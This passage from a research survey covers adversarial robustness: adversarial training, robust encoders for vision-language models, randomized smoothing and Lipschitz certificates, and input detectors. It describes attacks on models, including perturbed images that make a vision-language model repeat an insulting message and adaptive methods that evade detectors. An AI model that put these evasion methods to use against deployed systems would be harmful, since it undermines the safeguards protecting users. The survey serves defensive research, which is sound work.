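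The theory doesn't cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed some that teach a new network nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile patterns are, and argues that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

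*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many adversarial patterns are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, there is no sharp line between robust and non-robust features, and a model that stops using the non-robust ones may also lose some real detail.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

The artificial task shows that a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy can be unavoidable, even with unlimited data, but not that it is unavoidable for photographs. The result depends on the task having only one robust feature, and on that feature being wrong 5% of the time. People recognise dogs very reliably from features that small perturbations hardly affect, which suggests that photographs have much better robust features than the task does.

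Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that the trade-off isn't inherent in the usual image datasets. They measured the l-infinity distance between images with different labels. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest such pair differed by 0.21 (54 steps out of 255), almost seven times the usual perturbation limit. In SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the smallest distance was three times the limit after they removed three faulty images.

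They then proved that if classes are at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that withstands every perturbation smaller than r. It assigns each image to the class with the nearest possible member. If an attacker changes a dog image by less than r, it remains closer to the dog class than to any other.

The proof is sound, but the measurement is weak evidence that its condition holds. An l-infinity distance of 54 steps means only that at least one of the 3,072 colour values differs by that much, which is true of almost any two unrelated photographs. The task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, even though no model for that task can be both highly accurate and robust. In a sample of 50,000 examples with 10,000 weak features each, the closest two from opposite classes would typically be more than 4 apart, about 70 times the budget of 0.06. Yang and colleagues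 acknowledge that they measured the images in the datasets, not all the images that could occur.

Their experiments on training are more persuasive. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood PGD on about 93% of its training images but only 43.5% of the test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to discourage memorising, raised the robust accuracy of one TRADES model from 48.6% to 52.3%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. Dropout didn't help standard adversarial training, but the TRADES result shows that there isn't always a trade-off between robust and clean accuracy.

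Later results support this. Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by about eight points, from 95.2% to 87.3%. The current leader on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, only about a point below the ordinary network on the same list. The best ordinary networks get close to 100%, so some loss remains, but much of the original loss seems to have come from too little data and too small a network.

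### More data and more computing

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. If adversarially trained networks fail mainly because they memorise, they need more, and image generators can supply them. Researchers train a generator on the original pictures, use it to produce millions of new labelled ones, and run adversarial training on the mixture. RobustBench shows how far this has gone for perturbations of up to 8/255:

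| Model | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | none | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, 2021 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, 2023 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| *Adversarial Robustness Limits*, 2024 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

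The quality of the generated images matters as well as their number. The 2023 method, by Zekai Wang and others, used newer diffusion models. With a smaller network and 20 million images, it reached 67.31%, while the 2021 method reached 63.38% with a network of the same size and 100 million images. The two methods also differed in other training details, so better images may not explain the whole gain.

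The 2024 model still led the table in April 2026. The entry just below it adds an extra operation to the same network. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was higher, at 75.28%, but an attack that used BPDA on the added operation reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network's. On CIFAR-100, the best entry on RobustBench is still the 2023 method, with 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy.

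Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who trained the leading model, tried to work out how much further this approach can go. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

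where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows. E is the loss that remains however large both become. Better generated images lower E, and they also change B, which sets how much the model gains from extra data.

The formula helped them match the 2023 method with 20% less computing for training and 70% less for running the finished model. With a larger training budget, they beat it by three points.

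Bartoldson and colleagues predict that even with unlimited, perfect images, robust accuracy will level off at around 90%, which is roughly their estimate of human accuracy on perturbed images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors that AI companies were using in 2024. That is about a billion times as many operations as their best model took, which was a little over 10²¹.

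The exact ceiling could be badly wrong because it is extrapolated over nine orders of magnitude. The formula also describes one training recipe, so a better algorithm or network design would follow a different curve. But the near-term conclusion doesn't depend on that extrapolation, since the 2024 model used six times as many generated images as the 2023 one and gained three points.

Much of the computing in adversarial training goes to attacking the model at every step. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, with the usual ten PGD steps, each training step takes nine times as much computing as an ordinary one. Rodriguez-Munoz's *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* describes an alternative that penalises large gradients on unaltered images, without running attacks. On ImageNet, it reached 52% robust accuracy with 60% of the computing that adversarial training used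 to reach 56%.

A method that works directly on the gradients needs a careful test for gradient masking. Of the 30 models Scionis and colleagues tested, the model trained with this method was the one on which AutoAttack's l2 perturbations were least effective compared with their full pool of attacks. AutoAttack still did almost 94% as much damage as the full pool, so most of the robustness is probably real.

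### Robust image encoders for vision-language models

In most vision-language models, a small connecting layer converts the image encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Many systems use a ready-made encoder from CLIP. An attacker can compute gradients through the whole system and use them to change the picture so that the model answers incorrectly.

Adversarial training of the whole system is expensive, so most defenders retrain only the encoder and put it back. Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *AdPO*, describe the main approaches. TeCoA trains the encoder to match each perturbed image with the text for its correct class. FARE, also known as Robust CLIP, needs no labels. If φ is the new encoder and φ₀ is the original, FARE minimises

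the maximum over allowed δ of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖².

The new encoder should therefore respond to a perturbed image as the old one did to the clean image. The rest of the system was built for the old encoder's output, so it can often use the new encoder without being retrained.

These encoders make the system worse on clean images, which AdPO tries to avoid. It shows a small vision-language model clean and perturbed versions of an image, then trains the encoder so that the model is more likely to give its answer to the clean image than its answer to the perturbed one. The defender can then use the encoder in a larger system.

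In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan tested how much protection this kind of encoder gives. They used LLaVA on 500 images from each of two captioning and four question-answering datasets. One attack was guided by a single correct answer. A stronger one tried several, then used more precise arithmetic to attack the images that had resisted.

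They compared FARE with encoders that other researchers had trained adversarially from the start, on image-text pairs collected from the web. In some runs, they also applied adversarial training to the connecting layer and the language model. These are the average results under the stronger attack at 8/255, with captions scored by how well they match human-written ones:

| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
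|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Adversarial from the start | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, plus adversarial training of the language part | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

FARE's captioning score was 39.0 under the weaker attack, three times its score under the stronger one. AdPO did better than FARE but was also weak under the stronger attack.

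Malik and colleagues blame FARE's weaker results on the requirement that its encoder stay close to the original CLIP. That may be part of the reason, but the encoders also differed in the amount and type of training data. FARE's encoder was adversarially trained only on ImageNet, while the better encoders used web-scale data. Another encoder in the study was also adversarially trained only on ImageNet but didn't have to stay close to CLIP, and it did worse than FARE, scoring 7.3 on captions and 10.1% on questions. It was a smaller network, so this isn't a clean test either, but training on images and text at scale looks more important than removing the requirement to stay close to CLIP.

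Adversarial training of the language part worked only with a robust encoder. With ordinary CLIP, it cut the clean captioning score from 100.3 to 54.8 and left the system with no robustness. This makes sense because the encoder stayed fixed, so when a perturbation scrambled its output, the language model had too little reliable information left for training to help. Retraining a robust encoder along with the rest of the system lowered the captioning score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

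### More reasoning at answer time

Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which offers another way to use more computing to improve robustness. A model that looks at a picture repeatedly and checks its first impression might detect a problem. Earlier work by Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues found that longer reasoning made models much better at resisting malicious text but helped far less with images. Perturbed pictures made for other systems fooled o1-v, an OpenAI reasoning model, 46% of the time, and the longest reasoning tested reduced this only to 39%.

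In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) proposed that reasoning helps a model follow its instructions, including instructions to resist manipulation, but can't do much if the image encoder's output is already wrong. They predicted that extra computation at answer time would help mainly when training had already made the model partly robust.

The test used three versions of LLaVA: the ordinary one, one with a FARE encoder, and one with adversarial training throughout, including web-scale training of the encoder. Their average scores on standard tasks under attack were 1.0, 20.1 and 61.5, respectively. Each model had to describe a photograph containing an insulting message, while the attacker perturbed the picture by up to 16/255 to make it repeat the message. In half the runs, the prompt also told the model to ignore any text in the image.

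McDonald and colleagues measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to repeat the message. After 300 steps of PGD, adding the instruction raised the loss from 12.4 to 21.1 for the most robust model, but only from 7.0 to 7.2 for the FARE model. The ordinary model did worse with the instruction than without it, and the attack succeeded.

This result fits the prediction, but the experiment was small, with two runs per setting and one type of message, and it tested an extra instruction rather than longer reasoning. In a related experiment, the researchers repeated a sentence describing the picture several times in the prompt, as a crude way to use more computation. The attacker then needed many more steps to fool the most robust model.

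The most direct test used InternVL 3.5, an open model that does reason before answering. Longer reasoning made it only slightly more robust with its ordinary encoder, but helped much more after McDonald and colleagues retrained the encoder using FARE's method. In one example, both versions had to identify a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The retrained model mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning and answered correctly. The original model mentioned it four times, concluded that it wasn't there, and answered incorrectly.

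The perturbed images in that test came from an existing collection made to fool other models. An attacker who knew the retrained model would be much harder to defend against, because they could compute gradients through its encoder and search for an image that also misleads its reasoning. The LLaVA experiments did use white-box attacks, and there too the added instruction protected only the model that already had the most adversarial training.

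## The case for adding noise, voting and proving a limit

Adversarial training has held up well so far, but someone could still find a better attack. Supporters of certified defences therefore want a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget can change the model's answer on an image. Such a proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Proving this for an ordinary network is very hard. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that exactly checking a standard network is NP-complete, so the computation needed by known methods can grow extremely fast as the network gets larger. Most supporters therefore build a classifier that is easier to reason about.

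### From a vote to a guarantee

Randomized smoothing takes any classifier f, the base classifier, and builds a new one, g, out of votes:

g(x) = the class that f is most likely to choose for x + noise.

The noise for each colour value is drawn separately from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, σ is usually 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. Even at 0.25, the noise typically moves a colour value by about 64 steps out of 255, far more than an adversarial perturbation does.

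Earlier researchers had proved guarantees for this method, but loose ones. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest one possible for this kind of noise. Their procedure for certifying an image is:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the guess.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that class.
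3. From the count, work out a lower bound p on the true probability of that class, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above 1/2, return the class and the radius R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a fraction p of a bell curve lies. R is an l2 distance, and no perturbation shorter than R can change g's answer.

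Suppose σ is 0.5 and 99,100 of the 100,000 copies of a picture get the label "dog". Then p is at least 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, and R is about 1.16.

### Why the bound holds

The noisy copies form a cloud of points around the image. When an attacker moves the image, the cloud moves with it. The defender knows that f labels at least 99% of the original cloud "dog", but not where the rest lies. In the worst case, the rest lies at the edge of the cloud on the side the attacker is moving towards, so the cloud moves into the wrongly labelled region as fast as possible.

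In that case, only the position along the attacker's direction matters. The cloud is a bell curve with standard deviation σ along any direction, and 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its centre. The wrong region therefore starts 2.33σ from the centre. The vote changes only when half the cloud is inside that region, so the attacker has to move the image by 2.33σ, or 1.16. After a move of 0.5, at least 91% of the copies still get the label "dog".

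Cohen and colleagues proved that no other arrangement of the 1% is worse. They also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius without knowing more about f, because the worst arrangement might be the real one. The argument doesn't require f to be robust, or even a neural network, so the method works with models far too large for an exact check.

### What the radius covers

Within an l2 radius of 1.0, an attacker can change one pixel by 255 steps or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps. The usual benchmark attack changes every colour value by up to 8 steps, so its l2 length can reach 1.74 on a CIFAR image and 12.2 on a 224 by 224 colour image, both of which exceed the radius of 1.16.

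The certified radius R does give a weaker guarantee against l-infinity perturbations. Dividing R by the square root of the number of colour values in the image gives the largest change an attacker could make to every value without leaving the certified region. For a radius of 1.16, this is about 5.3 colour steps on a CIFAR image but only 0.76 of a step on the larger image.

More noise gives a larger radius but makes images harder to recognise. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies agree, the lower bound on p allows a radius of only 3.2σ, and 100,000 copies raise this to 3.8σ. Certifying a radius of 12.2 with 100,000 copies would require a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

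### Turning a denoiser into a proof

The vote is useful only if f can recognise very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) wanted to certify existing classifiers without retraining them. With an ordinary ResNet-50, they could certify correct answers on only 4% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5.

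One solution puts a denoising network in front of the classifier. The system adds noise to each copy of the image, removes as much of it as possible, classifies the results and returns the class with the most votes. The theorem holds for any base classifier, so it also covers the denoiser and classifier combined. Adding the denoiser raised certified accuracy, the share of images that the system classifies correctly with a large enough radius, from 4% to 33%.

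This defense resembles the input transformations that attackers had broken. But Guo and colleagues' transformations had to remove the attacker's perturbation, while Salman and colleagues' denoiser only has to remove random noise that the defender added and whose distribution the defender knows exactly. If the denoiser works badly, the classifier mislabels more of the noisy copies and the certified radius shrinks, but the guarantee remains valid.

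Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser both to restore the picture and to preserve the classifier's answer. When they couldn't see inside the classifier, they trained the denoiser on substitute models and still reached 31%. They also used the method on commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model. Diffusion models expect a noisy image faded by a factor of √α, as in DiffPure's noising formula. Smoothing adds noise without fading the image, so they chose the diffusion step at which

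σ² = (1 − α)/α,

and multiplied the noisy image by √α to match. They then denoised it in one step instead of many. This was much faster, and classifiers were also more accurate on the results. Carlini and colleagues suggest that each extra step adds fresh noise and can only destroy information about the original.

These are the certified accuracies on ImageNet, with the best noise level for each radius:

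| l2 radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Salman and colleagues, 2020 | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 33% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 14% | 54.3% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 6% | 38.1% |
| 2.0 | 19% | not reported | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 12% | not reported | 13.1% |

Certifying larger radii also lowers clean accuracy. For Carlini and colleagues' system, it fell from 82.8% at the noise level used for a radius of 0.5 to 60.0% at the level used for 2.0 and 3.0. Classifiers trained specially for smoothing still beat this system at 3.0, and the best of them certified 23.4%. On CIFAR-10, after some fine-tuning of the classifier, Carlini and colleagues certified 79.3% at 0.25, 65.5% at 0.5 and 35.5% at 1.0. Part of their lead over earlier systems comes from using models trained on extra data, which most of those systems did not have.

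*DiffSmooth* (2023) adds a second, local round of smoothing after the diffusion model, and reports higher certified accuracy than eight earlier methods.

DiffPure's robustness at 8/255, by contrast, has only been measured, and adding a majority vote would not prove it. Its noise on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a σ of about 0.17. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all received the same label, the theorem would certify a radius of about 0.64, little more than a third of the 1.74 needed to cover 8/255.

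### Limiting how fast the output can change

Smoothing works because adding noise limits how quickly the vote can shift as the image changes. Brau and colleagues express this limit as a Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If p is the true share of the vote for a class, Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any base classifier. Other defences build a similar limit into the network itself, so they don't need noise or voting.

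If a network's scores have a Lipschitz constant L, measured in l2 distance, the certified radius is

R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

The √2 accounts for an attacker who lowers the top score and raises the runner-up at the same time. With L = 1 and a gap of 0.7, the radius is about 0.5. One ordinary pass through the network gives both scores, and the guarantee is deterministic rather than statistical.

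Ordinary networks have Lipschitz constants too, but computing them exactly is NP-hard, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a simple upper bound, but it quickly becomes too loose to be useful. If each of 32 layers can stretch a change by 20%, the bound is about 340. Designers therefore keep every layer's constant at 1, often by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it.

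The network also has to learn large gaps between its scores, but a large gap alone doesn't protect it. In one example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network classified a CIFAR-10 image with a gap of 10.2, and a perturbation of length 0.07 removed that gap. A network with a constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this approach up to networks with one or two billion weights. Earlier designs spent a lot of computation forcing free parameters into orthogonal matrices. LipNeXt keeps the matrices orthogonal during training by moving them only along the set of orthogonal matrices. It also replaces convolutions, the usual way to combine neighbouring pixels, with simple shifts that preserve distances. The table compares it with BRONet, a leading design from 2025:

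| Certified accuracy | BRONet | LipNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, radius 0.14 | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, radius 0.28 | 67.4% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10, radius 0.42 | 54.5% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet, radius 0.14 | 40.7% | 41.2% |

The gains are small given that LipNeXt is more than seven times as large as BRONet on CIFAR-10 and more than twenty times as large on ImageNet, although on ImageNet LipNeXt was trained without the generated images that BRONet used. On CIFAR-10, adding generated images helped more than changing the design, raising one LipNeXt network from 43.3% to 54.9% at a radius of 0.42.

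Smoothing still certifies more images at larger radii. At a radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, LipNeXt reached 22.4% certified accuracy, against 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network. Carlini and colleagues reached 54.3% with smoothing in 2022, and even the original smoothed network, trained without extra data, reached 37%. Lipschitz networks are much faster, but the constraint seems to make large datasets much harder to learn. LipNeXt's clean accuracy at that setting was only 41.0%.

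Standard attention, the core operation in most large language and vision-language models, has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the constraint rules it out too. Brau and colleagues know of no attention-based model with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Why the guarantees weaken as images grow

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would give equally natural guarantees for other norms. This has worked for l1 perturbations. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) used uniform noise to reach 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an l1 radius of 1.0, compared with 40% for an earlier method. For l-infinity perturbations, three papers from the same year found a serious obstacle.

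Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) give the simplest proof in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*. The proof uses a base classifier that adds up all d colour values and changes its answer when the total crosses a threshold. If the attacker raises every value by ε, the total rises by εd. The noise in the total has a standard deviation of only σ√d, because independent draws mostly cancel. The attacker can therefore change the vote with an ε of only a few times σ/√d.

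The linear cat classifier failed for the same reason. A real network may not behave like this, but a certificate meant to hold for any network must hold for one that does.

Kumar and colleagues proved that the problem affects any symmetric, continuous noise that the defender draws independently for each colour value. If the top class gets 99% of the vote and the runner-up gets 1%, the l-infinity radius is at most about 7.1σ/√d. Gaussian noise already gives 2.33σ/√d, so a different choice of noise could at most about triple the radius. With σ = 0.5 and a 224-by-224 image, the limit is 2.3 steps of colour, below the usual ImageNet budget of 4.

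Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, extended the result to noise that isn't independent from pixel to pixel. Keeping the same l-infinity radius as images grow requires the variance of the noise on at least 99% of the colour values to grow in proportion to d, so the noise eventually overwhelms the picture. They conclude that certifying an l2 radius and dividing it by √d is close to the best smoothing can do. Yang and colleagues found a similar limit even when the defender can choose different noise for every image.

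There may be ways around these theorems. They apply to certificates that use only the vote shares, and Yang and colleagues point to a method that gathers more information about the base classifier, though it was 100 times slower. Cohen and colleagues observe that larger images can tolerate more noise. Doubling an image's height and width replaces each pixel with four, and averaging those four pixels cuts the noise in half, so σ could double without hiding more of the picture. In principle, this cancels the loss from the larger d, but accuracy on ImageNet is already falling steeply at σ = 1.0, well short of the 3.2 needed for 8/255.

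*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) tries to avoid the limit by smoothing in a space with fewer dimensions. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues that even l2 guarantees shrink as d grows, and cites an upper bound on the radius that contains a factor of 5/√d. This seems too pessimistic for the usual noise, because the bound also contains the typical length of a noise draw, which grows like σ√d. The √d factors cancel, leaving a limit of about 5σ at any image size.

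### Are certificates too small and too slow to matter?

Critics of smoothing have a good case that it is slow. Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. Carlini and colleagues used 100,000 copies of each CIFAR-10 image, which takes about two minutes at their reported speed. For ImageNet, they used 10,000 copies of each image and reported a running time of 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. Each ImageNet certificate would therefore take about eight minutes if that figure covers a whole batch, or about four hours if it covers one copy.

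A working system doesn't need a certificate for every answer, though. With only 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet system answered in 0.15 seconds and was 65% accurate, although it abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. Certification may also get faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) estimates the effect of the noise with a locally linear approximation of the network, and reports certifying images almost ten times faster than standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy. Lipschitz networks avoid this delay altogether.

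The objection about size is harder to answer. On CIFAR-10, the best smoothing systems listed by Carlini and colleagues reach about 40% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 1.0, which guarantees robustness to l-infinity changes of only 4.6 steps. The leading adversarially trained model keeps 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8 steps. Better attacks may close some of that gap, but the dimension theorems show that much of it could come from the proof technique, which has to assume the worst about the base classifier.

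Supporters reply that a certificate is the only robustness result that no later attack can reverse. This is true of the theorems, but real systems can fall short of them. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues guarantees the winner of a vote over unlimited noisy copies of the input. An attacker within the certified radius can still push that vote close to a tie, which makes a system with a limited number of copies keep abstaining. Each smoothing certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. And a certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable, so a wrong answer can be certified too.

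The software can be wrong as well. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and others found exploitable errors in the code of GloRo, a Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the code certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance. A more general problem is that the power method, a common way to estimate a layer's Lipschitz constant, approaches the true value from below. Stopping it early gives too small a constant and therefore too large a radius. Other methods approach the value from above, so they don't have this problem.

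For small l2 budgets, certified accuracy is already only modestly below the accuracy that unproven defenses reach under attack. At a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% accuracy, while DiffPure scored 70.00% with one copy and 77.65% with 50 under the attack of Du and colleagues. The systems differ in more than the proof, but a stronger attack could lower only DiffPure's figures.

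## The case for detecting and rejecting altered inputs

Models that use adversarial training or certified defences usually lose some accuracy on ordinary images, because they have to answer correctly whether or not someone has altered the image. A detector only has to recognise that an image is suspicious. The system can then refuse to answer, ask for another image or pass the case to a person.

Supporters give two reasons why detecting altered images should be easier than classifying them correctly. A detector only has to decide whether an image is normal, while a classifier has to work out what the picture originally showed. The attacker also has to fool both the classifier and the detector within the same limit on changes to the image. Rejecting an input is often acceptable, too. A door with face recognition can ask a visitor to look at the camera again, although a self-driving car can't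 refuse to interpret the road. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) add in *Feature Squeezing* that detecting an attempted attack may matter as much as answering correctly, since attackers will occasionally succeed by luck even against the strongest defence.

### What detectors look for

Many detectors test whether an image, or the network's response to it, is statistically unusual. Some check the image for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels. Others check the network's internal activations, often using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a response lies from the clean average in units of its normal spread. If a unit averages 5 on clean pictures of dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, an image labelled "dog" that produces a 9 is four standard deviations from the average.

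*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a statistical detector for models like CLIP. The detector measures how well an image matches a fixed set of general text prompts. A small network then classifies the image based on how much the match scores differ from those of clean images, how irregular they are across related prompts, and how much they shift when the image changes slightly.

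Feature squeezing compares the model's answers before and after a simple transformation. Xu and colleagues used colour-depth reduction, which removes small changes to many pixels, and smoothing, which removes large changes to a few. The detector adds up the differences in probability across all classes:

score = sum over classes of |probability before − probability after|.

Suppose a model gives a clean picture 90% "dog" and 10% "cat" before squeezing, and 86% and 14% afterwards, for a score of 0.08. A perturbed copy might go from 5% "dog" and 95% "cat" to 80% and 20%, for a score of 1.5, which is high enough to be flagged. The transformation has less to do here than in the defences of Guo and colleagues, because it only has to change the wrong answer, not restore the right one.

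The feature-squeezing detector was 99.74% accurate against two simple attacks, on an even mix of clean and perturbed images. Against the stronger Carlini-Wagner attacks, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports accuracy of 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) made perturbations that produced the same wrong answer with and without squeezing, which kept the detector's score below its threshold. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) found that stronger settings of existing attacks could also get past the detector, with little visible distortion.

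### Checking the description against the picture

Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, proposed a detector for vision-language models, and presented it at a computer-vision workshop in June 2026. It works in three steps:

1. The vision-language model describes the image.
2. A text-to-image model draws a new picture from the description.
3. The system compares the two pictures using image encoders, and flags the input if they are too different.

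If an attacker makes the model describe a dog as a birthday cake, a picture generated from that description will show a cake and won't match the original. Comparing the two pictures is appealing because it tests for the harm itself. A perturbation may leave no statistical trace, but it has to make the description wrong to achieve anything.

However, the comparison relies on image encoders, which adversarial perturbations can also fool. In one test with a single encoder, MirrorCheck caught 36.8% of perturbed images and wrongly flagged 63.6% of clean ones, probably because the attacker had used the same encoder to make the perturbations. Fares and colleagues therefore choose the text-to-image model and several encoders at random for each input, and add a little noise to the encoders' weights. Against attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector, this version was between 81% and 99% accurate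 on six vision-language models and 67% accurate on a seventh, MiniGPT-4.

They also tried an adaptive attack that combined BPDA and EOT. With seven or more encoders, the detector was still more than 98% accurate. But the test used only ten pairs of images and target descriptions, and even if the attack failed on all ten, its true success rate could still be about 26%. In another adaptive test, where the attacker knew every encoder, accuracy ranged from 50% to 85%. Guessing would score 50% on an even mix of altered and unaltered images. Evading the detector did weaken the attack, since the adaptive perturbations produced descriptions less similar to the attacker's target.

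### The ten-detector study

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten early detectors, including second networks trained to recognise perturbed images, statistical tests, and checks based on blurring or randomness. Six were much less effective than their inventors had believed, even against a strong attack not designed to evade them. Against attacks designed for each detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

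Grosse and others defended a classifier by training it to put perturbed images in an extra class. On MNIST, it detected 98.5% of perturbed images made to fool the original network. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average l2 size of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. On CIFAR-10, the defence was poor even without an adaptive attack, since detecting 70% of perturbed images meant also flagging 40% of clean ones.

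Gong and others used a separate detector in a similar defence. Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier into a single function with an extra "adversarial" class, whose score exceeded all the others exactly when the detector flagged the input. An ordinary targeted attack on this function, which had to fool both the classifier and the detector, again always succeeded. They concluded that the properties these detectors relied on came from particular attacks and weren't intrinsic to adversarial examples.

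### What later evaluations found

Attacking a classifier and a detector together is harder than attacking either alone. The usual approach minimises

classifier loss + λ × detector loss,

where the first term is low when the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, the second is low when the detector stays silent, and λ sets the balance. If λ is too large, the attack can spend its whole budget on making the image look very normal while the classifier still answers correctly.

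Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, removed the need for λ. At each step, their attack works on the classifier if it still gives the wrong answer from the attacker's point of view, and on the detector otherwise. One version also removes the part of each step that would undo progress against the other network. They tried it on four detectors that nobody had yet broken, with a budget of about 2.6/255 and thresholds that flagged 5% of clean images:

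| Detector | What it checks | Attack success, original paper | Attack success, Bryniarski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Traces of weaknesses planted in training to lure attacks | 2% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | Internal activations | at most 13% | 83% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | Disagreement with a second classifier that transforms the image | at most 9% | 93% |
| Steganalysis | Differences between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% |

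At 8/255, the attack succeeded every time against all four detectors. For the steganalysis detector, Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the original system's final decision stage with a small neural network, so they tested the principle more than the exact system.

Detectors of adversarial patches (visible altered areas of an image) have had similar trouble. *SpaNN* (2025) describes an adaptive attack designed for one patch detector that also pushed two others, Jedi and Themis, far below their originally reported performance.

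The best recent result comes from training the detector against adaptive attacks, as *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) also does. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) copy the classifier and train the copy, called the verifier, to correctly label perturbed images that fool the original and are also hard for the verifier. The system flags an input when the verifier gives a low probability to the original classifier's answer.

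On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with about 5% false alarms, 57% of successful perturbations got past this detector. Four older kinds of detector let through 98% to 100% when targeted in the same way. An l2 attack got past the verifier 96% of the time, though its budget of 3.0 was six times the usual one. In a single comparison, Vashagh and Razavi-Far left out adversarial training, and the share of l-infinity perturbations that got through rose from 54% to 99.8%. The improvement therefore comes mainly from adversarial training, and the detector is largely a robust classifier used for detection.

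### How a detector yields a classifier

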